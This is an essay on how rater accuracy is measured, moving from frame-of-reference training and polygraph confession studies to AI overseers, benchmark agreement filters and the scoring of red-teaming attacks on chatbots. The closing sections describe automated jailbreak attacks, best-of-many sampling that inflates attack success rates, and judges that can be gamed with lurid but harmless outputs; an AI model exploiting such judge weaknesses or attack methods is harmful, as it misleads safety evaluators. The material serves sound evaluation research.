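The psychologists Bernardin and Buckley proposed the method in 1981, after courses that warned raters about common mistakes had produced inconsistent results. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical session, which lasts about 45 minutes. Its data come from four earlier studies in which 471 American undergraduates rated managers on analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and interpersonal sensitivity.

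The trainer hands out the rating scales, reads the definitions aloud and describes what a manager does at each level. For example, a manager who states the purpose of a meeting and asks for the employee's views shows leadership. The trainees then watch a practice video of someone who is good at some things and bad at others. They rate the person, write their ratings on a whiteboard and discuss them. Finally, the trainer tells them which score the person should have received on each quality, and why.

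For the test, the students watched two videos, each showing an executive playing a sales manager in a meeting with a subordinate. One executive had done well in a real assessment and the other badly. The researchers compared the students' ratings with what the literature calls "true scores". Three graduate students in psychology, with an average of three years' experience as assessors, had produced these by rating each video separately and then agreeing on joint scores.

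### What "accuracy" means in these studies

Researchers can measure the distance from the experts in several ways. In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach divided it into four parts. If a rater scores several managers on several qualities, subtracting the experts' scores leaves a grid of errors, and the average squared error is the sum of four components:

| Component | The mistake it captures |
|---|---|
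| Elevation | Being too generous or too harsh overall |
| Differential elevation | Overrating some managers compared with others |
| Stereotype accuracy | Overrating some qualities compared with others, across all managers |
| Differential accuracy | Misjudging which manager is strong in which quality |

Another common measure, Borman's differential accuracy, is the correlation between the rater's scores and the experts' scores across managers, calculated separately for each quality. The choice of measure matters because a rater who marks everyone exactly one point too low is off by a full point on elevation but perfect on Borman's measure.

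*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the early studies. It found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations (d = .83), according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many studies and estimated d = .50. A typical trained rater is closer to the experts than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate, and about 69% by the second. Even the lower estimate is four times the average effect of clinical experience. Roch and colleagues suggested that the estimates might differ because of the samples, the number of results and the accuracy measures.

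The gains were largest on Borman's measure and on behavioural accuracy, which is how well raters register what the person actually did. Anyone can check on the video whether a manager asked for the employee's opinion, so a gain in behavioural accuracy is more than a change of taste. But trainees who have just learned which behaviours count also know what to watch for, and they may do no better with behaviours the trainer never mentioned.

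### Less scatter or a different standard

Some of the improvement in ratings would be real even if the experts were wrong. For a group of raters, the average squared distance from any fixed score is:

average squared distance = variance of the ratings + (average rating − fixed score)²

If training makes the ratings less scattered without moving their average, the ratings get closer to the experts' score, but also to every other possible score, including the correct one. If training moves the average towards the experts' score, the raters become more accurate only if that score is nearer the truth.

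Both changes appear in Gorman and colleagues' results. For the better manager, the average ratings of trained and untrained students, on a scale from 1 to 5, differed by at most 0.1 points on any of the five qualities. The trained students' ratings were much less scattered, with standard deviations of 0.56 to 0.64, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for the untrained students. Combining the averages and standard deviations gives a typical distance from the experts' scores of about 0.62 points with training and 0.85 without it. Almost all of that difference comes from reduced scatter.

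Training lowered students' ratings of the weaker manager. Trained students gave an average overall rating of 2.67, compared with 2.94 for untrained students. On leadership, the experts gave this manager 2.7, while untrained students averaged 2.82 and trained students 2.44, so training moved the students' average from above the experts' rating to below it. If the experts' leadership rating was too harsh, the trained students' average was too harsh by an even larger margin.

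The trained students also separated the two managers more clearly. The difference between the good and the bad performance accounted for 55% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 34% for the untrained students. This is evidence that the trained students weren't giving everyone a safe middle score, although two videos are too few to show how they would handle less obvious cases.

The untrained students had heard the definitions and seen a general film about assessing employees, but had not practised. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) compared training with a more demanding control condition to find out which parts of the training work. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the benefit. The content of the training made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate.

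### The objection to "true scores"

In 1988 the psychologists Sulsky and Balzer questioned whether true scores deserve the name and preferred to call them "true score estimates." Gorman and colleagues summarize their criticisms: researchers produce the scores in different ways, the experts often disagree, and the results may not fit the researchers' original idea of a true score.

Trainers teach raters how experts see good performance, and researchers then score those raters against experts who see it the same way. In a 2009 study by Gorman and Rentsch, trained raters' ideas about performance were closer to an expert's than untrained raters' ideas were, and this partly explained why their ratings were more accurate. The result shows how the training works, but it would be the same if the expert's ideas were mistaken.

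Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared the judgments of 85 psychology students with both expert ratings and facts. One group of students had no training, and four groups took different courses. One course covered the dimensions of performance and a shared frame of reference, one covered observation, one covered common rating errors, and one combined all three. The students rated an office worker on video, and the researchers compared their ratings of the worker's tasks with those of expert judges. The students also watched a short film about a disrupted flight and said which of 155 listed events had happened in it. The film contained 115 of them.

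Students who took the combined course agreed most closely with the experts. On the film, everyone's scores improved with each round of testing, and the type of training made no difference. Training therefore increased agreement with experts without improving observation. However, the two tests covered different material and the groups had only 15 to 19 members, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in observation. Students also learned what the courses were meant to teach. For example, those who had studied rating errors did better on a quiz about them.

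Defenders of the training can reply that an organization needs a shared standard. Otherwise, one examiner might pass a nurse whom another would fail for the same performance. In *Teaching raters to see*, Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026) define accuracy as how closely a rater's understanding of performance matches the rubric's criteria. In their view, a good rubric contains what experts have agreed about excellence, and raters need practice before they can recognize it in a real conversation. They want to reduce novices' unstable judgments but accept that experts may still differ in meaningful ways. In *Guidelines*, Kogan, Hatala and colleagues (2017) likewise advise medical schools to train observers to use common standards, and rate the support for this advice as moderate.

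This reply is convincing only for matters the organization can decide. A hospital can decide that its nurses must introduce themselves by name, but it can't decide whether an injection technique damages a vein. Most rubrics mix the two kinds of question, and a single accuracy score does not show which kind a trainee has improved on.

In *Where Student Teachers Struggle* (Kim, 2026), 161 student teachers in Seoul watched a 97-minute training video and then marked three essays by ninth-graders on four criteria, each out of 10. Three teachers with at least ten years' experience had agreed on the reference scores. When these three teachers marked essays separately, their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kim therefore calls their joint scores a professional benchmark, not a true score, and describes the accuracy figures as alignment with that benchmark.

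The student teachers' largest error was on the focus of the weakest essay (its unity and clarity of purpose), which they overrated by an average of 3.12 points. A gap that large probably reflects something beginners miss. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. The student teachers underrated the strongest essay by an average of 0.69 points, but that gap could also have arisen because the experts scored it slightly too generously.

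### A workshop for medical examiners

Frame-of-reference training does not always bring raters closer to the reference scores. In *Effects of a rater training on rating accuracy* (2014), Weitz, Vinzentius and colleagues studied 21 German physicians who graded 242 medical students on a head-to-toe examination of a healthy volunteer. Eleven of the physicians, chosen at random, attended a 90-minute workshop a few days before the exam. They graded four videos of student examinations, and for each item the physicians whose grades diverged most had to justify them. The moderator then pointed out the faults in each performance.

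Three observers later graded recordings of 218 of the exams, and the middle of their three grades was the answer key. The trained physicians' grades were no closer to it than the untrained physicians' grades. The trained group graded more strictly, which brought its overall level closer to the observers', but its physicians still disagreed with the key about individual students. Even so, ten of the eleven felt more secure in their judgment after the workshop.

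The key was weak. Only one of the observers was a faculty member, and the other two were fifth-year medical students. The students tended to agree, so they largely determined the middle grade. Their grades matched the key 61% and 75% of the time, while the stricter faculty member's matched it only 30% of the time. A physician who graded exactly like the faculty member, the most qualified observer, would have looked inaccurate.

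All three observers had also taken the same training as the physicians in the workshop group. If the training had taught a shared view, the trained physicians should have done better on this key, but they did not. With only 21 raters, the study could have missed a small benefit. The trained physicians also happened to be older and more experienced, although experience had no detectable link to accuracy.

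Other studies of medical examiners have had equally inconsistent results. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 of them in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*. Some reported modest gains in accuracy or agreement, while others found little change or stricter marking. The review includes a 2026 randomized trial by Yeates and colleagues, which involved 171 assessors from 12 medical schools. Before marking, the trained assessors watched an excellent and a borderline performance and discussed the expected scores. They were no more accurate overall, but they marked a borderline performance more accurately, and fewer of them gave extreme scores.

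Training may help most when raters begin far from the standard. *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, a 2023 study of physical therapists, found that those whose scores initially agreed poorly with the reference scores improved and kept the improvement for a month. Those who already agreed closely did not improve. Chance can produce part of such a pattern, because people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next, so the comparison with untrained therapists matters.

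A few researchers have used scripted performances, which depend less on a panel's opinion because the script sets the level in advance. Weitz and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Cook and colleagues in which training did not help raters match the scripted levels a month later. In an earlier trial by Holmboe and colleagues, training made raters stricter, but both trained and untrained raters could already tell three scripted levels apart. Scripts are imperfect answer keys too, because a script records only what its writer meant to show. In Cook's trial, there was some disagreement with the intended levels.

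### Tests written by a programme's developers

Education researchers have found a similar problem when the people who design a teaching programme also write the test used to evaluate it. *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) compared 645 studies of programmes in preschool, reading, mathematics and science. The average effect was about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests.

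Differences between the programmes could explain part of that gap. Slavin and Madden (2011), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, reduced this problem by looking at studies that used both kinds of test. In those studies, the average effect was about half a standard deviation in both reading and mathematics on tests closely tied to the programme, but close to zero on independent tests.

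A test can favour a programme without any dishonesty. If a course teaches fractions with number lines, its designers will naturally include questions about number lines, and pupils from other classes may never have seen one. *Making Sense of Effect Sizes* (Wolf and Harbatkin, 2023) also found larger effects on tests whose makers had a possible stake in the programme than on other tests. Neither study quality nor the type of programme explained the difference, and the paper concluded that the two kinds of test measure partly different things.

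The independent test is not always better, because it can miss real progress. A broad mathematics exam, for example, may contain only two questions on fractions. But a school that buys the fractions course to improve mathematics in general needs to know that the gain may be limited to the way the course presents fractions. Similarly, someone who hires a trained rater to find faults needs to know that the rater's gain may be limited to the way the training presents them.

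### Screening and coaching AI raters

AI companies and researchers often write the rules for raters, label the practice items, and use similar labels to decide which raters are good at the job. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, OpenAI's procedure for hiring and instructing raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked chatbot replies, and OpenAI compared their answers with its own researchers' labels. It aimed for about 75% agreement on both tasks and a high score for written answers to sensitive requests. The people it hired received detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

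The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group from the same suppliers who had not taken the screening test. Screening therefore did not produce a visibly more uniform group, and neither figure shows which group was better at recognizing a bad reply.

More recent projects use similar methods. *SafeTutors* gave raters a ten-item entry test, and *EduIllustrate* gave extra feedback to raters who disagreed with the group. Both steps help by removing careless raters, but they can also favour raters who share the key's mistakes.

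Suppose candidates must match at least eight of ten labels to pass a test of two-option items, and the labels are right 85% of the time. As calculated earlier, someone with a true accuracy of 70% agrees with the key on 64% of items if their errors are independent of the key's, and on 85% if they make all of its errors. The candidate with independent errors has a 24% chance of passing, and the one who shares the key's errors has an 82% chance. A perfect rater also has an 82% chance, failing whenever three or more of the ten labels are wrong.

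Coaching can then teach the key's mistakes to raters who did not make them before. In the earlier example, a rule treats any reply with a medical disclaimer as safe. If a new rater flags such a reply because it contains a fatal dose, the coach marks the flag as an error and explains the rule. The rater passes the next similar reply, and their score rises because they have learned to ignore a danger they had noticed without help.

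Much of what coaches teach is legitimate policy. A company may decide that its chatbot should not recommend a political party, and raters can learn this only from the company. Coaching may also help them spot real faults, such as invented references. A higher score on the laboratory's own items could result from any of these kinds of learning.

### Separating the rulebook from the faults

A test that separates them needs new items, written by people outside the laboratory, with answers that do not depend on its rulebook. Pharmacists could write replies about medicines, some with doses above the published maximum. Programmers could write short programs, some with a bug they can show makes the program fail. The writers should not have seen the rulebook, or they may include only the faults it lists.

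Researchers would randomly assign raters to coaching or to the same amount of practice without it, then test both groups on new items from the laboratory and on the outside items. The practice group is essential because practice alone can improve ratings, as McCusker and Hauenstein found. If the coached raters do better than the practice group on both sets, they have learned something about faults beyond the rulebook. If they do better only on the laboratory's items, they have probably learned the rulebook. If they do worse on the outside items, they have learned some of the laboratory's mistakes.

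The outside items must include sound replies as well as faulty ones. Several of the medical studies found that training made examiners stricter, and a stricter rater catches more faults just by objecting more often. Suppose a rater checks 50 faulty and 50 sound replies, and flags 30 of the faulty ones and 10 of the sound ones. After coaching, the rater flags 40 faulty replies and 20 sound ones. The catch rate has risen from 60% to 80%, but the rater still judges only 70 of the 100 replies correctly.

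## How the choice of test cases raises scores

A test that lacks hard items overstates overseers' skill, even if its answer key is perfect. Hard items are often missing because the items whose answers researchers can establish most confidently tend to be easy.

### Keeping only what the judges agree on

Suppose an overseer marks 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. The overseer marks 95% of the 60 easy replies correctly and 55% of the 40 hard ones. That makes 57 + 22 = 79 correct, so the overseer's true accuracy is 79%.

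Researchers who want a reliable answer key might ask three other judges of the same ability and keep only the replies on which all three agree. If the judges err independently, all three agree on 86% of the easy replies (0.95³ + 0.05³) but only 26% of the hard ones (0.55³ + 0.45³).

| | Easy replies | Hard replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| After filtering | 51.5 | 10.3 | 61.8 |
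| Overseer's correct answers after filtering | 48.9 | 5.7 | 54.5 |

The overseer's true accuracy on the remaining replies is 88%, because hard replies now make up 17% of the test instead of 40%. Correcting the key would not change the score. The judges' shared verdict is wrong on about 6% of the remaining replies, but the overseer scores 88% whether graded against that verdict or the truth.

In the study of hate speech on TikTok, the independent expert agreed with the crowd's majority more often on comments where the crowd was unanimous.

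Filtering can also distort a measured gain. If a project tests its raters on all 100 replies in spring and only on agreed replies in autumn, their scores rise by 9 points although nobody has improved. If it filters both times, it can understate progress. Training that raises accuracy on hard replies from 55% to 75% improves overall accuracy by 8 points, but the filtered test shows a gain of only about 3.

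### Confessions as proof of guilt

Research on the polygraph, or lie detector, is the classic case. In the most common version, the comparison question test, an examiner records a suspect's breathing, blood pressure and skin response while asking two kinds of question. Some are about the crime, such as "Did you stab John?" Others are about common misdeeds, such as whether the suspect has ever hurt someone to get revenge. If the suspect reacts more strongly to the questions about the crime, the examiner concludes that the suspect is lying about it.

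To find out how often polygraph examiners are right in real investigations, researchers need to know who was guilty, and they usually rely on confessions. Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, explains why this leaves out the examiners' mistakes. Police interrogate suspects who fail the test, and some of those suspects confess. Police have no reason to interrogate a guilty suspect who passes, so the error seldom comes to light. An innocent suspect who fails is unlikely to confess, so that error stays hidden too.

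Researchers then collect the cases that ended in a confession and ask a second examiner to score the recordings without knowing the facts. Two examiners usually give a recording similar scores. In one set of 267, the reliability of the scores was .93. The second examiner therefore looks accurate largely because the sample consists of cases that the first examiner got right.

In 1991 Iacono illustrated the problem with a thought experiment, which Honts and Thurber quote and criticize in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). He imagined 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a lie detector no more accurate than a coin toss. Police test the guilty suspect first in half of the cases, and they test the second suspect only if the first one passes. One in five guilty suspects who fail then confesses, and nobody else does.

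Police would carry out 1,200 tests under these rules, and 600 would give the wrong result. Only 60 crimes would end in a confession. The guilty suspect would have failed the test in all 60 cases, and in 20 of those cases an innocent suspect would have passed first. A researcher who studied the cases with confessions would therefore find 80 tests, all of them correct.

Real studies are less extreme. Iacono counted about a dozen that relied on confessions, with accuracy ranging from about 50% for innocent suspects to nearly 100% for guilty ones. He knew of only one that had tried to avoid this selection, his own 1991 study with Patrick, which used Royal Canadian Mounted Police cases. They chose cases in which nobody had confessed after the test, then looked for confessions that emerged later in the investigation. The test correctly classified 57% of the innocent suspects. They could not calculate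 a comparable figure for guilty suspects, because police generally stopped investigating once someone had failed the test.

### The reply from defenders of the test

Honts and Thurber object that the thought experiment's assumptions are unrealistic, because few crimes have exactly two suspects and they know of no study in which the test performed at chance. These objections are fair if the experiment is taken to describe police work, but selection can also raise the figures for a moderately accurate test. The size of that effect has to be measured from data.

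*Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2002) looked for the bias in US Army investigations. If confessions pick out the cases where lying is easiest to detect, guilty suspects who confess should have more incriminating polygraph recordings than guilty suspects who don't. The study compared 177 suspects who had confessed with 61 who had not, but whose guilt was clear from other evidence, such as urine tests or surveillance tapes. A computer scored the recordings, and the groups' average scores did not differ detectably. The published statistics imply that the computer classed 76% of the confessors and 77% of the others as deceptive, with inconclusive results counted as errors.

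This is evidence against a large bias among guilty suspects in the Army's system. It is weaker evidence about examiners, because human scoring decided who was interrogated, and the computer's method had agreed with human scorers only 69% of the time in earlier work. The Army also questioned suspects some days before the test and usually did not test those who confessed at that stage, so Krapohl and colleagues limit their conclusion to agencies with similar practices. Only 16 innocent suspects met the study's criteria, too few to establish how often innocent people fail the test.

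They also report Honts's objection to the Canadian figure of 57%. One "innocent" suspect failed a test about stealing a diamond ring, then admitted that his brother had stolen it and that he himself had sold it. Patrick and Iacono counted the result as an error, but Honts argued that the test had detected a real attempt to deceive.

*A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) combined 138 sets of results. In 11 studies with typical results, 86% of decisions were correct, excluding inconclusive tests. On a correlation scale where 1 is perfect, laboratory experiments averaged .64 and field studies .76. Experimenters know who is lying because they assign people to commit a mock crime, so confessions cannot explain the laboratory result, and the test seems to detect something.

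The higher field figure is harder to interpret. Honts and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the suspects' motivation, and people under criminal investigation have more at stake than volunteers, which could explain the gap. Selecting cases by confession would produce the same gap. Two field studies used paired tests instead of the usual confessions to establish who was lying, and they scored .72 and .80. Those scores are evidence against a large bias, although researchers dispute that method too. Honts and colleagues call the methods of field research "disturbingly invariant" because almost all the studies depend on confessions.

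Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), argue that the test is better than chance but its error rate is unknown. The evidence supports that position better than either side's stronger claims, since confession studies do not establish an accuracy of 90% and the thought experiment does not show that the test is useless.

### Verification bias

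Medical researchers call the general problem verification bias. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, describe its usual form. Doctors are more likely to order the definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose first test was positive. If researchers leave out everyone who never had the definitive test, they overestimate the share of sick people the first test detects and underestimate the share of healthy people it clears.

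The same thing can happen when a company checks its overseers' work. Suppose a rater reads 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 100 are dangerous. The rater flags 60 of the dangerous replies and 90 of the safe ones. Specialists then examine all 150 flagged replies but only a random tenth of the rest.

| | All replies | Checked replies only |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies flagged | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 64 (94%) |
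| Safe replies passed | 810 of 900 (90%) | 81 of 171 (47%) |

The rater appears to catch nearly every dangerous reply because the specialists never saw 36 of the 40 it missed. The specialists examined a random sample of the unflagged replies, so the company can correct the figures by counting each reply in that sample ten times. It could not do this if they had examined no unflagged replies, or only those that drew complaints.

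The studies of drug recognition experts had selective verification, since laboratories rarely tested drivers whom the officers had cleared. Re-checking only the items on which an overseer and the key disagree is another kind. Using confessions as the key for polygraph tests can inflate scores more than the usual medical form of selective verification does. It leaves out innocent suspects who fail the test as well as guilty ones who pass, so measured accuracy can be too high for both groups.

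Stahlmann and colleagues also warn against dropping patients with intermediate results. Some of these patients may have early-stage disease, and without them the study compares the clearly ill with the clearly healthy. An agreement filter can have the same effect on chatbot replies.

### Judging proposals for AI safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) presents a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. For now, the test scores models by their agreement with experienced researchers, though later results might show which proposals were worth pursuing. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated 135 proposals from 1 to 5. An AI model had written the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers independently rated each set, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised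 their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

To see how dependable these preferences were, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's choice between two proposals with the choices of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. For proposals that answered the same question, agreement was as follows:

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
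| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion did not raise agreement across all preferences. Agreement rose to 68% only among preferences held with strong confidence, about a fifth of the total. The 83% figure comes from only 18 comparisons. For proposals that answered different questions, requiring a two-point difference raised agreement from 64% to 79%, based on 135 comparisons.

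Discussion may still have improved the confident judgments. Averaging the partners' original scores gave an agreement of only 57%, so the rise to 68% probably did not come from pooling two opinions, though the samples are small. Talking could help by letting partners correct each other's mistakes. In the recorded discussions, 17% of 129 disagreements arose mainly because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know about relevant earlier work. Other disagreements were more fundamental, with 23% coming from different expectations, for example about how widely a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count.

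The final test uses only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and, after discussion, chose between with strong confidence. That left 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which reduced the test to 92.

They estimated that other researchers agree with the key on 77% of these pairs. Often no other researcher had rated both proposals, because the proposals answered different questions. In those cases, the team drew a score for each proposal at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the author of the label, and checked which proposal scored higher. The estimate covers 85 pairs, because the other seven produced ties. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals. Without the four proposals that appeared most often, the 77% estimate falls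 to about 70%.

The filters had a legitimate purpose. If experienced researchers match a key only 53% of the time, a model's failure to match it is weak evidence about the model. Baig and colleagues say they looked for cases where people agree, because disagreement leaves the right answer unclear. They also chose pairs by one researcher's confidence and scores, rather than simply deleting the pairs on which the others disagreed.

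The paper's description of 77% as the researchers' "accuracy" is easy to misread. When one researcher was confident and saw a large difference between two proposals, other researchers' scores matched that researcher's preference about three times in four. This doesn't mean that researchers can identify the better of any two proposals 77% of the time, because the filters removed most of the close calls and nobody knows whether the preferred proposals really were better.

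The 53% agreement also does not prove that the researchers lacked skill. If one proposal in each pair was better and the researchers' errors were independent, two people who were each right 62% of the time would agree on 53% of pairs. By the same calculation, 77% agreement would mean that each was right 87% of the time. If they shared a mistaken preference, such as one for fashionable methods, their accuracy could be much lower.

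The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on 60% of the pairs. It matched the key on 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the key, and on 56% of the 16 pairs where most opposed it. Keeping only those 63 pairs would have raised its score by 4 points. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance because the second has only 16 pairs, and another model, Kimi K3, did about equally well on both.

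### Agreement gates and disputed items

Some tests include a case only if enough experts agree on the answer. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) proposed this rule for a test of design judgment. At least three experts choose the better of two items, such as posters, logos or book covers, and the pair enters the test only if at least 60% of them agree.

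In the first trial, the gate could not have excluded any pairs, because when three experts each choose one of two options, at least two must agree, which is 67% agreement. All 250 pairs passed, and the experts were unanimous on 247. With seven experts, the gate could exclude some pairs, because a four-to-three split is only 57% agreement.

The pairs were easy before any expert saw them. In three of the four categories (books, brands and technical design), all five AI models in the trial chose the experts' favourite every time. Wu and colleagues call this a "difficulty ceiling" and advise treating such a category as unmeasured rather than solved. A stricter gate would make the problem worse because it would remove the few pairs on which the experts differed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their gate could discard disputes about taste that are interesting in themselves.

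The main argument for filtering is that a disputed item may have no right answer. If one designer prefers a crowded poster and another a sparse one, marking either wrong would measure agreement with the key. If all 40 hard replies in the first example were like this, the 79% figure would be meaningless, and the researchers would be right to remove those replies. But if the items were computer programs that either contain a bug or do not, every item would have a right answer, and the filter would remove the programs that best distinguish a skilled reviewer from an average one.

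Disagreement alone does not show what kind of test item researchers have. Three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies about mental health disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Keeping only the replies they agreed on would remove many of these, and researchers could then learn little from a rater's score about how well the rater judges conversations in which a mistake could be fatal.

Researchers who use a gate can at least report how many items it removed. In the first example, it removed 38 of the 100 replies. A reader who knows this and that the overseer got 88% of the other 62 right can work out that accuracy on all 100 was between 55% and 93%.

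## How red-teamers' success is counted

Unlike raters, who judge replies that somebody else has chosen, red-teamers have to provoke the replies themselves, so nobody can write an answer key in advance. Instead, a judge decides afterwards whether each attempt worked. The judge may be the red-teamer, another person, a list of phrases or an AI model. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. If one judge counts 20 of a red-teamer's 50 attempts as successful, the rate is 40%. A stricter judge might count only 5 of the same attempts, for a rate of 10%.

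The judge's verdict is a proxy for red-teamers' success, and it would be an incomplete one even if the judge never made a mistake. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they do not show whether anyone could use it. Reports on these exercises also rarely include a check of how much a motivated person could have found with an ordinary web search.

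### Eight judges and the same replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 reported an attack success rate. Twenty-three gave no definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the model that did the judging, and only five developed their own.

To see how much the judge matters, the researchers used an automated attack to send 520 harmful requests to each of two chatbots, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The first author labelled all 1,040 replies and counted 48 successful attacks, a success rate of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Eight automated judges then assessed the same replies. One searched for phrases typical of a refusal, three were classifiers that detect harmful text, and four used GPT-4o, each with a different set of instructions.

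On the same 520 Llama 3 replies, one judge counted 10 successes (1.9%) and another counted 40 (7.7%), the lowest and highest rates from any judge. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies, but they disagreed on 112, including 39 of the 48 that the first author had labelled as successes.

Agreement with the human labels ranged from κ = .81 for the best judge to .21 for OpenAI's moderation tool. The tool missed 35 of the 48 successes and counted 45 failures as successes. It still matched the human labels on 92% of replies, but only because successes were rare. A judge that labeled every reply a failure would have matched 95%.

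Some of these errors would distort a comparison between red-teamers. Of the 34 Llama 3 replies that the moderation tool wrongly counted as successes, 32 contained a refusal phrase. Most answered requests about weapons, so a red-teamer could get credit for a refusal that mentioned a bomb. Another classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 involved misinformation such as fake news. That classifier would make a red-teamer who specialized in misinformation look far less skilled than one who specialized in hacking.

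Even with the same judge, the success rate depends on the cutoff. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

Some of the disagreement arose not from error but because judges use different criteria. Some mainly check whether the chatbot did what the request asked, and others whether the result could hurt anyone. For example, one chatbot was asked for fake news and wrote a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that the story was false. The phrase search counts this as a success because the reply contains no refusal, but a person might reasonably call it harmless.

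The human labels came from one person, who wrote the rules after a pilot round and could not check some claims, such as those about the history of an unfamiliar country. The κ values therefore measure agreement with that person, not accuracy. The attacks were automated and the two target models were old, so any conclusion about human red-teamers is an inference. It is plausible because a judge that counts refusals as successes will do so whether a person or a program provoked them, but people may provoke replies that are easier or harder to judge. Even a poor judge can detect a large difference between attacks. All eight judges rated a second, much stronger attack at least 58 percentage points more successful than the first.

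### What two success rates must have in common

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate comparable things, with the same definition of success, similar goals and conditions, and the same way of pooling attempts. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The second, measurement validity, is that the requests and the judge must accurately capture what the rates are meant to estimate.

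Pooling is easy to overlook. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one. For each request, the new method generated 392 replies, and a model picked the most promising one for the judge. The established method got one reply per request. If each reply has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98%:

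1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98

Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model 160 requests, 50 times each, without using any attack. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose two red-teamers each have a 10% chance of success on any attempt. On average, one who gets a single attempt per goal will reach 10% of their goals, while one who gets ten independent attempts per goal will reach about 65%. An employer who saw only these percentages would hire the second, even though the two are equally skilled.

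The goals also have to be comparable. Some "harmful" requests in that earlier study were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so. A red-teamer given a list like this could score well simply because the chatbot had no reason to refuse.

Instructions can also change the success rate even when the attacker stays the same. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same AI attacker and the same judge, varying the instructions and the target model. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that explicitly defined harm with lower ones. People may respond differently, but the success rates of two groups of red-teamers given different instructions are not directly comparable.

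Using the same judge for everyone does not guarantee a fair comparison either. If t is the share of attempts that produce a harmful reply, d the share of harmful replies that the judge counts, and f the share of harmless replies that it also counts, then on average:

measured success rate = d × t + f × (1 − t)

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two chatbots each give harmful replies to half of all attacks, and the judge classifies 80% of each chatbot's replies correctly. But the judge labels as harmful 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the harmless ones from the first chatbot, compared with 76% and 16% from the second, so the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%. Two equally good red-teamers could likewise get different scores if their styles of attack lead the judge to make different errors.

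### When the better red-teamer scores lower

Suppose two red-teamers, A and B, each make 50 attempts against the same chatbot. The same judge scores both, and it catches every harmful reply but also counts some harmless ones as harmful.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted successes | 30 (60%) | 15 (30%) |
| Harmful replies | 5 (10%) | 12 (24%) |
| Harmless replies counted as successes | 25 of 45 | 3 of 38 |

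Red-teamer A has twice as many counted successes as B, even though B got more than twice as many harmful replies. This could happen if A gets the chatbot to write lurid stories that contain nothing dangerous, while B asks narrow technical questions. The judge mistakes menacing language for danger, which raises A's count far more than B's.

Suppose A makes another 50 attempts and sees the judge's verdict after each one. A notices that the judge nearly always counts lurid stories as successes, and gives up on the technical questions, which usually fail. This time the judge counts 40 successes, but only three of the replies are harmful. A's success rate has risen from 60% to 80%, while the share of attempts that expose a real danger has fallen from 10% to 6%.

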